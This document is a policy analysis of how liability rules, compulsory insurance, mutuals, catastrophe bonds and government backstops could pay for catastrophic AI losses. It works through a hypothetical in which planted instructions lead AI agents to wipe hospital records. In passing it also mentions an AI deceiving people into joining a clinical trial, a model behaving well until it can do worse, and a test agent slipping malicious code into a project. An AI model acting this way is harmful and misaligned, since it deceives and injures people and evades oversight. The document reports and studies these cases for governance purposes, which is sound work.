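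Now suppose the law requires the company to carry $20 billion of liability insurance, the most that Trout thinks commercial insurers could offer one firm. The catastrophe would still wipe out the company's own assets. If the premium falls in line with the risk, the testing saves the company another $20 million, but the total savings are still $10 million less than the cost of the testing.

| What the company has at stake | Yearly saving from the testing | Does it pay $50 million? |
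|---|---|---|
| Its own $20 billion | $20 million | No |
| The same, plus $20 billion of insurance at a fixed premium | $20 million | No |
| The same, plus $20 billion of insurance at a premium that tracks the risk | $40 million | No |
| The full $100 billion | $100 million | Yes |

The third row leaves out the insurer's cost of capital. If the insurer held capital for the whole $20 billion at 10 percent a year, the premium would be about $2 billion, and nearly all of it would pay for the capital. Halving the risk would reduce that premium by only about $18 million.

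The company also has no selfish reason to buy this insurance, because a $100 billion judgment would bankrupt it with or without the policy. The payout would help the victims, not the shareholders. This is the usual argument for making such insurance compulsory, and there is some evidence for it. Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies, which Trout cites, found that an insurance requirement can improve outcomes.

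One theoretical objection is that a company near bankruptcy may take more care than the model predicts, because its victims can't collect money it has already spent on precautions. This effect is small for rare disasters, and in the example it is worth about $50,000 a year to the company.

### Are the leading developers judgment-proof?

In 2025 Trout concluded that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay an unexpected $20 billion judgment. He thought many of the leading AI start-ups probably couldn't, though OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money. He put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion and its valuation at about $60 billion.

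Those figures are now far out of date. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, 2026). By the end of June it had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway (Williams, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, 2026). Its November securities filing showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and a return to an operating loss (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

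A company with $65 billion at stake would save $65 million a year from the testing in the example, so it would pay its $50 million cost. It would still refuse testing that cost $80 million, even though society would gain $100 million. Growth has therefore made the largest developers less judgment-proof, but it has not solved the problem for the worst harms.

Victims might also collect much less than the cash balance suggests. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. If a catastrophe bankrupted the company, suppliers whose contracts it had broken would compete with victims for its remaining assets. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities and warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity (Sellers,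 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company says its current policy may not provide "sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

Shavell's model includes only the assets a court could take. The owners of a $965 billion company would lose much more than its cash if a catastrophe destroyed it, and on that basis halving the risk is worth $965 million a year to them. But if extra testing delays a release and raises the chance of losing the company's value to a competitor by 0.1 percentage points, that added risk cancels out the benefit.

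This is roughly why Trout no longer thinks that judgment-proofness is the main problem for the largest developers, a conclusion that surprised him because he had argued the opposite. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He worries more that companies are racing for market share and that each would rather let its competitors pay for safety research. He also suspects that the developer most willing to race ahead is the one that most underestimates the danger.

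Some developers may also care about more than money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit, and that a trust can elect most of its directors. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much this structure would affect a decision about whether to delay a profitable release.

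The software company in the deletion case does not have comparable wealth. Its insurance would pay at most $25 million, and a large judgment for the patients could bankrupt it. Trout expects compulsory insurance to have a greater effect on small companies like this one, because an ordinary-sized policy can greatly increase what they have at stake.

### Can an insurer do a regulator's job?

In 2012 the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compared insurers to regulators, since both set standards of conduct and monitor behaviour. Insurers have commercial reasons to do this. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the money it would have paid out for each accident it prevents, and it can offer safer customers a lower price than its competitors do. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal safety agency did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags.

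The optimists also cite workplace safety. American states made employers clearly liable for injuries in the 1910s, and insurers began sending inspectors and safety engineers to their customers. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). Technology also improved in those years, so insurers weren't responsible for the whole decline.

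In 2022 Abraham and Schwarcz explained why insurers often don't do more to make their customers safer. An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a competitor that can charge less because it didn't pay for the improvement. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found that insurers that cover directors and officers often do little to prevent corporate misconduct. Shauhin Talesh found that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coach employers on avoiding lawsuits rather than on making workplaces fairer.

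Trout argues that the effect depends on the risk, the policyholder and the insurance market. Studies of pollution insurance support him. Insurance sometimes made companies less careful about frequent, minor pollution, but it seems to have reduced the harm from rare, expensive events such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks.

Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that injure strangers, who can't punish a careless seller by leaving as customers can. A large policy also gives the insurer a reason to investigate before anything goes wrong, because waiting to learn from the first claim would be too expensive. But insurers exclude most of these catastrophes today, so Trout would require the few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover each for named catastrophes, and forbid them to buy it from their own captive insurers. He thinks a broader requirement with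 $100 million limits and the usual exclusions would achieve very little.

Trout works for AIUC, one of the new sellers of AI insurance, so his employer has an obvious interest in the outcome. He says that he finished the research before he joined and that AIUC didn't fund it.

### What happened in cyber insurance

The case against relying on insurers comes mainly from cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurance has done little in more than two decades to reduce policyholders' exposure to attacks. Companies didn't have to report most incidents, so insurers lacked data. Insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires that missed how safeguards worked in practice, and more thorough checks risked driving customers to a competitor. Insurers based most premiums on revenue and industry, so a company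 that improved its security often paid the same as before.

Insurers also struggled to learn which safeguards worked. After an attack, the lawyers they provided sometimes kept investigators' findings out of written reports because a victim might use them in court. If the software company's insurer did this after the deletions, the company's liability would fall, but the danger would remain because other companies building similar agents might never find out what went wrong.

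This also makes it less certain that insurance will lead to good record-keeping. An insurer that excludes the provider's failures wants detailed logs, but a liability insurer may worry that the same logs would prove that its own customer was careless.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be at least as bad for AI. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to count. For the rest, they prefer laws that make companies report their risks and safeguards, such as California's 2025 law.

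Trout agrees about reporting but thinks their account of cyber insurance is too pessimistic. Insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication. Cyber insurers' profits are weaker evidence of better security, since higher prices and exclusions can also produce profits.

His stronger argument is that even a crude premium discourages risky activity. If a provider's premium rises with its sales, each new customer costs a little more to serve, and the provider may expand more slowly. But the provider in the example would get no discount for its $50 million of testing, so crude pricing could reduce the number of AI agents without making any of them safer.

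### What nuclear inspections achieved

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from nuclear insurance. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers to inspect and rate plants, and adjusts each plant's premium based on what they find. The pool also shares its reports and recommendations with the operators (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*).

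Another insurer, which the operators own, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body with its own inspectors. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and to the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90 percent, while each plant has produced more energy. Trout says that insurers deserve much of the credit, but nobody has separated their contribution from those of the plant operators and the government regulator, which licenses every plant. The timing is also a reason not to give insurers too much credit. The insurance pool dates from the 1950s, but the operators didn't set up an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident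 in 1979. The insurers' inspections probably helped, but the industry was also already strictly regulated and had recently had a disaster.

AI insurance could resemble cyber or nuclear insurance, depending on the company. The deployers and the software company look more like cyber customers because there are many of them, their systems differ, and each buys a fairly small policy. The few leading model providers look more like nuclear operators, and an insurer could afford to employ specialists to examine them. But AI models change faster than reactor designs. An inspector who approved the provider's model in January would not have examined an update shipped in June, so the insurer would have to require tests of every update as a condition of cover.

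### When several companies could each prevent the loss

Shared causes can weaken incentives even when every company could pay its share. Suppose the deletions have a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and the provider and the software company could each pay half of the $20 billion. Either company could prevent the deletions for $30 million a year. If neither does, each expects to lose $100 million a year, so each would spend the $30 million if it knew the other wouldn't. But each would rather let the other pay, and if both assume that the other's safeguard will work, neither spends anything.

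A single insurer that covered both companies could solve this problem. It would see that one safeguard was enough and require it from whichever company could install it more cheaply. Trout similarly argues that a fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, so a fire insurer that covers the whole street gains from all of that protection. For AI, however, the insurer with the best reason to prevent the deletions is the one with the most customers who would suffer them, and prudent insurers try to avoid that position because of the accumulation risk.

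Joint and several liability also changes incentives, because the provider may have to pay the software company's share of the damages. This gives the provider a reason to require companies building on its model to limit what their agents can delete and to carry adequate insurance. But it also lets the software company take risks at the provider's expense.

A hospital's insurer has much less influence on the provider. It has a contract with the hospital and no right to see how the provider tests its updates. It could offer better terms to hospitals that use independently audited models, but one insurer's discount will rarely persuade a company with thousands of customers to change its testing. If the insurer excludes failures of the provider, it no longer has a financial reason to push for better testing.

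Insurance can still limit the damage. An insurer could require every hospital to keep a backup that the agent cannot delete. The attack would be just as likely, but a hospital that could restore its records within a day would lose much less than $10 million. This may be the most useful thing deployers' insurers can do, because it works whichever model fails and whoever caused the failure.

### Damages for near misses

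None of this gives a developer much reason to prevent a harm that would exceed its assets and insurance combined. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, proposes that courts punish the risk before the catastrophe happens. If an AI system causes a small harm in circumstances that could easily have led to an uninsurable one, the developer would pay compensation for the injury and punitive damages for the larger risk. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The system has shown that it will deceive people to complete a task, which might cause far worse harm next time.

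For the provider with $20 billion of assets, a $100 billion catastrophe would leave $80 billion unpaid. Suppose there are ten near misses for every catastrophe, and courts add $8 billion in punitive damages to each near miss. The provider then faces a 2 percent yearly chance of a near miss. If its $50 million of testing halves the chance of a near miss as well as a catastrophe, it saves $80 million a year in expected punitive damages, on top of the $20 million it saves in expected catastrophe losses. The total of $100 million equals the testing's value to society, so the provider pays for the testing.

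The effect of punitive damages depends on how many near misses occur. Weil writes that with 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages could address harms 1,000 times larger than the insurable limit, but that with only ten they probably couldn't deter the most extreme risks. He also accepts that a capable system might behave well until it has a chance to do something much worse. The most dangerous models could then produce the fewest warnings. Some near misses would also fall outside the rule because they injure nobody. When the UK AI Security Institute's test agent tried to slip malicious code into a public project, the maintainer refused it, so there was no victim who could sue.

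Courts would have to estimate the size of a disaster that didn't happen, which Weil acknowledges they can't yet do well. They would also have to depart from current American law, which normally reserves punitive damages for conduct worse than carelessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. An award of $8 billion to a patient with $4 million of injuries would be 2,000 times the compensation. The Court has allowed juries to consider the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused, which supports Weil's proposal. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it barred them from punishing a defendant directly for injuring people outside the lawsuit, who would be most of the people at risk in a near miss.

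Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, as Weil recognises. They would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, or to settle with victims before anyone asked what might have happened.

California and New York don't allow insurers to pay punitive damages, on the theory that a punishment means little if somebody else pays it, but other states, including Delaware, do. Where the ban applies, a provider with $20 billion would have to pay the $8 billion itself, and could, but the same award would bankrupt a small developer, which would be judgment-proof again. Where insurers may pay, a small developer could insure against part of the award, and its insurer would have a reason to look for warning signs. Whether the developer then took more care would depend on whether the insurer noticed its testing and lowered the premium for it.

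## Could mutuals, bonds or governments cover what private insurers refuse?

Punitive damages for near misses might prevent some catastrophes, but they don't set aside money for the victims of the next one. Other industries have ways to pay for disasters that ordinary insurers avoid, and several researchers want to adapt them to AI. A good arrangement for a loss like the deletions would pay without first settling every dispute about causes, hold enough money to cover the loss, and leave companies with a reason to be careful.

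### How nuclear operators share the bill

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped nuclear plant owners' liability for an accident to encourage private investment, and guaranteed the public a source of compensation. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site must have $500 million of private liability insurance, for which the average premium is about $1.5 million a year. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in all. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total coverage at about $16.3 billion, including a possible 5 percent surcharge.

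The act also channels claims to one payer. The reactor's owner must assume all liability for nuclear damage to the public, even if a supplier's faulty part contributed. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences. Victims still have to prove that the accident harmed them, but not how much each company was to blame. Under a similar law for AI, a patient injured because of the deletions could claim her full damages from the model provider, including the software company's 30 percent share and the attackers' 20 percent.

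Insurers paid quickly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. But the insurers paid only about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and no accident has ever required money from the industry's shared layer.

That layer could pay much more slowly. No owner has to contribute more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full $15 billion would take over six years. A hospital that had lost its records could close before the money arrived.

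The owners owe nothing above the cap, so victims depend on Congress for the rest. Congress must consider whether to provide more compensation, but the act doesn't specify where the money would come from. Trout and colleagues therefore make the promise sound firmer than it is when they describe the government as the scheme's third layer. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service puts the cap for a similar American accident at $47.8 billion. Critics call the act a subsidy because the industry doesn't pay the full cost of its worst possible accidents.

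The shared layer also does little by itself to encourage care, because the owner of the reactor that failed contributes the same amount per reactor as everyone else. Reactor owners have other reasons to be careful, since they would lose their plant in an accident and both insurers and the government inspect reactors. An AI developer might lose much less if one update failed.

### Making the developer the only defendant

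Trout proposed a version of this system for AI in 2024. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses. The law might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the involvement of biological or other weapons, or damage to critical infrastructure. The model's developer would have to carry insurance. It would be strictly liable, up to a cap, and nobody else could be sued.

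Trout argues that developers can usually prevent such losses most cheaply, and that their customers can do less to prevent them as models become more autonomous. Making only the developer liable also reduces legal costs and lets insurers commit more money, since one accident won't produce claims against every company in the chain.

The deletion case complicates this argument, because the software company could also have prevented the whole loss and would have less reason to do so if nobody could sue it. But Trout and colleagues explain that exclusive liability generally controls only whom the victims may sue, so the developer can still try to recover money from other companies afterwards. The companies then dispute the causes among themselves while the victims keep their compensation. However, a provider that had paid $20 billion and proved the software company 30 percent responsible would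 be owed $6 billion by a company with $25 million of insurance. The provider would do better to require safeguards in its contracts before anything went wrong.

Victims, too, would still face some disputes about causes. Trout would let the developer argue that a claimant wrongfully caused its own loss or failed to limit it. The provider could use this defence against hospitals that had switched off the approval step. A court would also have to decide whether the event was a Critical AI Occurrence, which could be difficult if the event only might have become catastrophic.

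The other main objection is that a cap leaves some victims with less than they lost. Trout replies that a company's assets already limit what victims can collect, so victims gain if lawmakers set the cap well above those assets and require insurance. He also doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful. His first point is a good answer for a start-up with $2 billion in assets. But if a developer holds tens of billions, a cap above its assets would far exceed the few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover that insurers might now sell it. Compulsory insurance could then pay only a small part of the loss, and the developer or some other fund would have to pay the rest.

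### The terrorism programme

After September 11, 2001, American insurers generally stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded in November 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares insurers' losses. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, described the rules in a statement to Congress, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (Naamane, 2025). The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as an act of terrorism and insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer pays a deductible of 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the eligible kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that. Neither insurers nor the government pays for the portion of a year's insured losses above $100 billion.

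Suppose the insurer that covers 200 of the deployers owes them $2 billion, and its eligible premiums last year were $3 billion. If the Treasury certifies the attack, the insurer pays the first $600 million. The government pays $1.12 billion of the remaining $1.4 billion, and the insurer pays the other $280 million, for a total of $880 million.

The Treasury might well refuse to certify the attack. It clarified in 2021 that the programme can cover some cyber policies. But an attack must still be violent or dangerous to people, property or infrastructure, and the attackers must intend to coerce the American public or government, or to influence policy. The patients' injuries would help show that the attack was dangerous, but the planted instructions are little evidence of what the attackers wanted. The damage must also generally occur in the United States, which may exclude records on a foreign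 server. If the flawed update had wiped the records without an attack, the programme would not apply.

With certification, the dispute is therefore about the attackers' motives instead of which cause predominated. Even if an attack is certified, the government shares the loss only if the private policy covers it. If a war exclusion bars a hospital's claim, for example, the insurer has no loss to share.

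Under the programme, the government charges insurers nothing in advance, but after losses of up to about $53 billion it must recover its money through surcharges on commercial insurance, collecting $1.4 billion for each $1 billion it pays. Trout and colleagues call this a straight subsidy, which is too strong for most attacks. They also cite a 2011 study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky as evidence that the programme created moral hazard. The surcharges fall on careful and careless policyholders alike, so they give policyholders little reason to prevent an attack. Naamane warns that a federal scheme for cyberattacks could have the same weakness if it doesn't require good security.

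The programme has at least shown that a government can reduce its share as private insurers recover. In 2003, the deductible was 7 percent of premiums, and losses of $5 million could trigger payments. But the programme remains untested in a catastrophe, because the Treasury has never certified an attack.

The programme expires at the end of 2027. On June 29, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026). The Senate unanimously passed its own extension on September 28. The two bills differ, so the chambers must agree on one version (Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Newsroom America reported that the House planned a further vote in the week of December 7.

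### Could the developers insure each other?

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading AI developers form one to cover catastrophes, with help from traditional insurers and reinsurers. The members would share the cost of safety research, which each might otherwise leave to its competitors, and would have a financial reason to check each other's work. Nuclear operators have a mutual of this kind for damage to their own plants.

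AI has far fewer developers to share the cost than nuclear power has reactors. Raising $15 billion from 95 reactors takes about $158 million each, but raising it from five developers takes $3 billion each. Suppose each of the five has an independent 1 percent yearly chance of owing $20 billion. If they share every loss equally, each exchanges a 1 percent chance of paying $20 billion for roughly a 5 percent chance of paying $4 billion. Each developer's expected cost is still $200 million a year, but a $4 billion bill is much easier to survive. This advantage shrinks if one disaster damages the whole industry's sales and share prices when the payment is due.

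A mutual that sold liability insurance wouldn't resolve disputes about causes either, because a hospital would still have to win its case or negotiate a settlement.

Membership could also be compulsory in effect. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer can't fully pay for a catastrophe it caused, the other leading developers should pay the rest. He models this on the funds that American states use to pay claims when an insurer fails. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, judged by measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

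If a model from the provider with $20 billion of assets caused a $100 billion catastrophe, four other developers with equal shares would owe $20 billion each. Friedman argues that this prospect would push developers to agree on safety practices, audit each other and share tools for controlling their models. Those agreements might need an exemption from antitrust rules. He points out that large American law firms own mutuals together even though they compete for clients.

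A developer may take more risks if its competitors must pay for the losses. Friedman's main solution is to make the developer use up its own money first. He also replies that developers already have this incentive because victims bear the unpaid losses, and that competitors would be better able than victims to demand changes. This is persuasive where the companies can inspect each other. But OpenAI and Google might not let a competitor examine an unreleased model, and that competitor could then owe $20 billion for a mistake it had no chance to find.

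Friedman's proposed measures of risk are also rather crude. Two developers with similar models and revenue would pay similar shares even if only one tested its updates properly. He considers letting the scheme pay before a developer runs out of money, for instance if the developer is close to an important safety discovery. That exception would be hard to administer because every developer in trouble would have an incentive to claim it qualified.

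Residual liability provides more money for claims but doesn't change who is liable in the first place. Friedman acknowledges that it has little effect if courts rarely hold developers liable. The hospitals' claims for financial losses could fail under the economic loss rule, in which case the other developers would owe nothing for them.

### Government insurance with fees set by experts

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover disasters too large for the whole industry to pay for, and charge developers for that coverage. Anyone who trains a model above a certain amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. Trout wants the fees to reflect risk. The government's old fees for insuring nuclear plants depended only on power output, so an owner could not lower them by running a plant more safely.

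No claims history exists to set them, so he would survey experts, including the developers themselves. Each expert would estimate the chance of a particular disaster and also predict what the others will answer. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum then pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Its information score is:

Score = ln(actual share of answers ÷ predicted share)

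Suppose 30 percent of experts put the yearly chance of a disaster above one in 1,000, but the experts as a group had predicted that only 10 percent would. That answer scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.10), or about 1.1. The opposite answer, which 70 percent gave and 90 percent were expected to give, scores about −0.25. The method rewards experts for reporting their private beliefs, even ones they think are unpopular. But honesty is the best strategy only if each expert expects enough of the others to be honest.

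Developers would have a reason to understate the risk in the survey, since that would lower their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee, surveying mostly independent experts, and fining people who collude. A developer might then exaggerate the risk to raise its competitors' fees, but Trout regards this as useful because it stops developers from agreeing to lie.

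If the fee equalled the expected loss, it could correct the incentives that ordinary insurance leaves in place. For the developer that might cause a $100 billion catastrophe, the $50 million of extra testing would cut the fee by $100 million a year, so it would want to pay for the testing. This works only if the experts know about the testing and are asked about that developer specifically. Trout's sample question covers any model trained with a given amount of computing power, so the answer would be the same for careful and careless developers. A fee for each large training run would also give the provider little reason to test a small later update like the one that caused the deletions.

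The scoring method can make experts report their estimates honestly, but those estimates may still be wrong. If nearly all of the experts underestimate a danger by a factor of ten, the fee will be too low by about the same factor. Trout says both this method and his plan for spending the fees need more testing.

He would use the money to add to developers' contributions to safety research. He recommends a formula called quadratic financing, which gives each project the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. A project with a single $4 million contribution gets nothing from the government. The formula therefore favours research that several competitors find useful.

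### Selling the risk to investors

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors before a disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes how an AI developer could use one:

1. The developer sets up a separate company to issue the bond.
2. Investors buy the bond, and the company keeps their money in safe assets.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly return, much like an insurance premium.
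4. If a defined disaster occurs, the company releases some or all of the money to pay for it, and the investors lose that amount.
5. If no such disaster occurs before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year. They would want a yearly payment of 10 to 14 percent, which covers that loss and adds four to six times as much for taking an uncertain risk. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million, or at most 2.5 percent of the cost of the deletions. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but at the same rates, bonds worth that much would cost developers $300 million to $700 million a year.

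Experience with cyber insurance suggests slower growth. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover, according to Trout and colleagues. They are expensive because investors must put up the full amount in advance, whereas an insurer can use the same capital to back many risks. Like insurers, buyers of AI bonds would also face the danger that a catastrophe would reduce the value of their other investments at the same time.

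The bond's trigger determines when investors lose their money. A trigger based on court-awarded damages would match the developer's liability closely, but victims might wait years for payment. One based on the industry's total AI losses would avoid disputes about which company was responsible, though it would weaken each developer's reason to be careful. A "parametric" trigger depends on something people can measure quickly, such as the length of an outage.

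A parametric trigger can replace proof of cause, but it may not match the actual loss, a problem insurers call basis risk. Suppose a bond pays if the provider's model is unavailable for 24 hours. The deletions would cost $20 billion without triggering it, because the model kept running, while a harmless two-day shutdown for repairs would trigger it. A trigger of "1,000 customers lose most of their records within two days" would fit the deletions, but someone would have to think of that failure before it happened.

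Even a perfect trigger determines only whether the bond's investors pay the developer. That money goes towards the developer's liabilities, so a patient might still have to prove that the developer owes her damages. If deployers or their insurers issued the bond instead, it could pay them without anyone proving the developer's fault.

A bond also creates moral hazard, since investors bear losses that the developer would otherwise pay. AI Frontiers proposes charging developers less if they score better on an independent safety index, which doesn't exist yet. It also argues that investors refusing to buy the bonds at a plausible price would be a warning about the risk. But they might also refuse because they don't understand the trigger.

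### Why these schemes don't yet cover a model provider's failure

Leung and colleagues compare six ways to deal with one provider's failure hitting many businesses at once. The table lists these in the order the team expects them to develop.

| Arrangement | What it helps with | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Promises by providers to cover customers' claims | Legal costs of copyright and similar claims | Providers won't accept open-ended liability |
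| Backup suppliers and contract guarantees | Dependence on one provider | The backup must work when needed |
| Captives and mutuals | Routine losses, with reinsurance for larger ones | Members need similar risks |
| Reinsurance pool | Losses that hit many insurers together | Hard to define who belongs |
| Catastrophe bonds | Shortage of insurance capital | No accepted trigger |
| Government support | Losses too large for private capital | No disaster has forced politicians to act |

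Businesses already use the arrangements in the first two rows, but neither would pay for wiped records on this scale. The others need data about incidents, agreement on what counts as a provider's failure, or a government willing to take on the cost. The order of the rows is a judgment about which arrangements are easiest, and one disaster could change it. Congress created the terrorism programme only 14 months after the September 11 attacks.

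CSIS wants Congress to prepare before that happens by designing a layered scheme like Price-Anderson for AI losses that private insurers can't absorb, and introducing it in stages. It also recommends a national database of AI incidents, because insurers and governments need to know how often systems fail. CSIS reports that China's government has announced measures to make AI insurance more available and affordable for businesses.

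Lawmakers could also require developers to buy cover, as Massachusetts did for drivers in 1927 and nearly every other state did later. AI Frontiers suggests requiring developers to have a minimum amount of catastrophe bond cover as a condition of their licence. A requirement works easily for cars because many insurers want to sell the policies. If a law required more AI cover than anyone would sell, it would in effect ban the developers from operating.

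### The deletions under a layered scheme

Suppose Congress makes the provider strictly liable for all the deployers' losses, including lost data and income, and bars claims against anyone else. The provider must have $500 million of private insurance and a $500 million catastrophe bond that the deletions trigger. For losses above this $1 billion, the five leading developers, including the provider, contribute up to $3 billion each, and the government pays the rest.

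In a second version, the provider must pay $10 billion from its own assets before the other four developers contribute. Each version pays the full $20 billion, but from different sources.

| Who pays | Developers share equally | Provider pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurer | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Bond investors | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Provider | $3 billion | $10 billion |
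| Other four developers | $12 billion | $9 billion |
| Government | $4 billion | Nothing |

In both versions, each deployer receives its $10 million without having to prove whether the update, the software company or the attackers mattered most. If the provider has enough assets, the second version is better for taxpayers and gives the provider a much stronger reason to be careful. Suppose better testing costs $30 million a year and halves a 1 percent yearly chance of the deletions. With equal shares, the testing saves the provider only $15 million a year, so it may decide not to test. If the provider pays first, the testing saves it $50 million a year. These figures assume the provider's premium and bond payments stay the same.

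The scheme would still need rules about which losses qualify. If it excluded attacks by foreign states, the dispute over who sent the attackers would return. If it applied only to losses above $1 billion, deployers hit by an attack that affected 90 of them and cost $900 million would have to rely on ordinary lawsuits and insurance. They could be worse off than today if private insurers had responded to the scheme by excluding every failure of a model provider.

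A much larger catastrophe, with losses of $100 billion, would also exhaust the private money. Insurers, investors and developers would pay $16 billion in the first version and $23 billion in the second. The government would have to pay at least $77 billion or leave those losses uncompensated.
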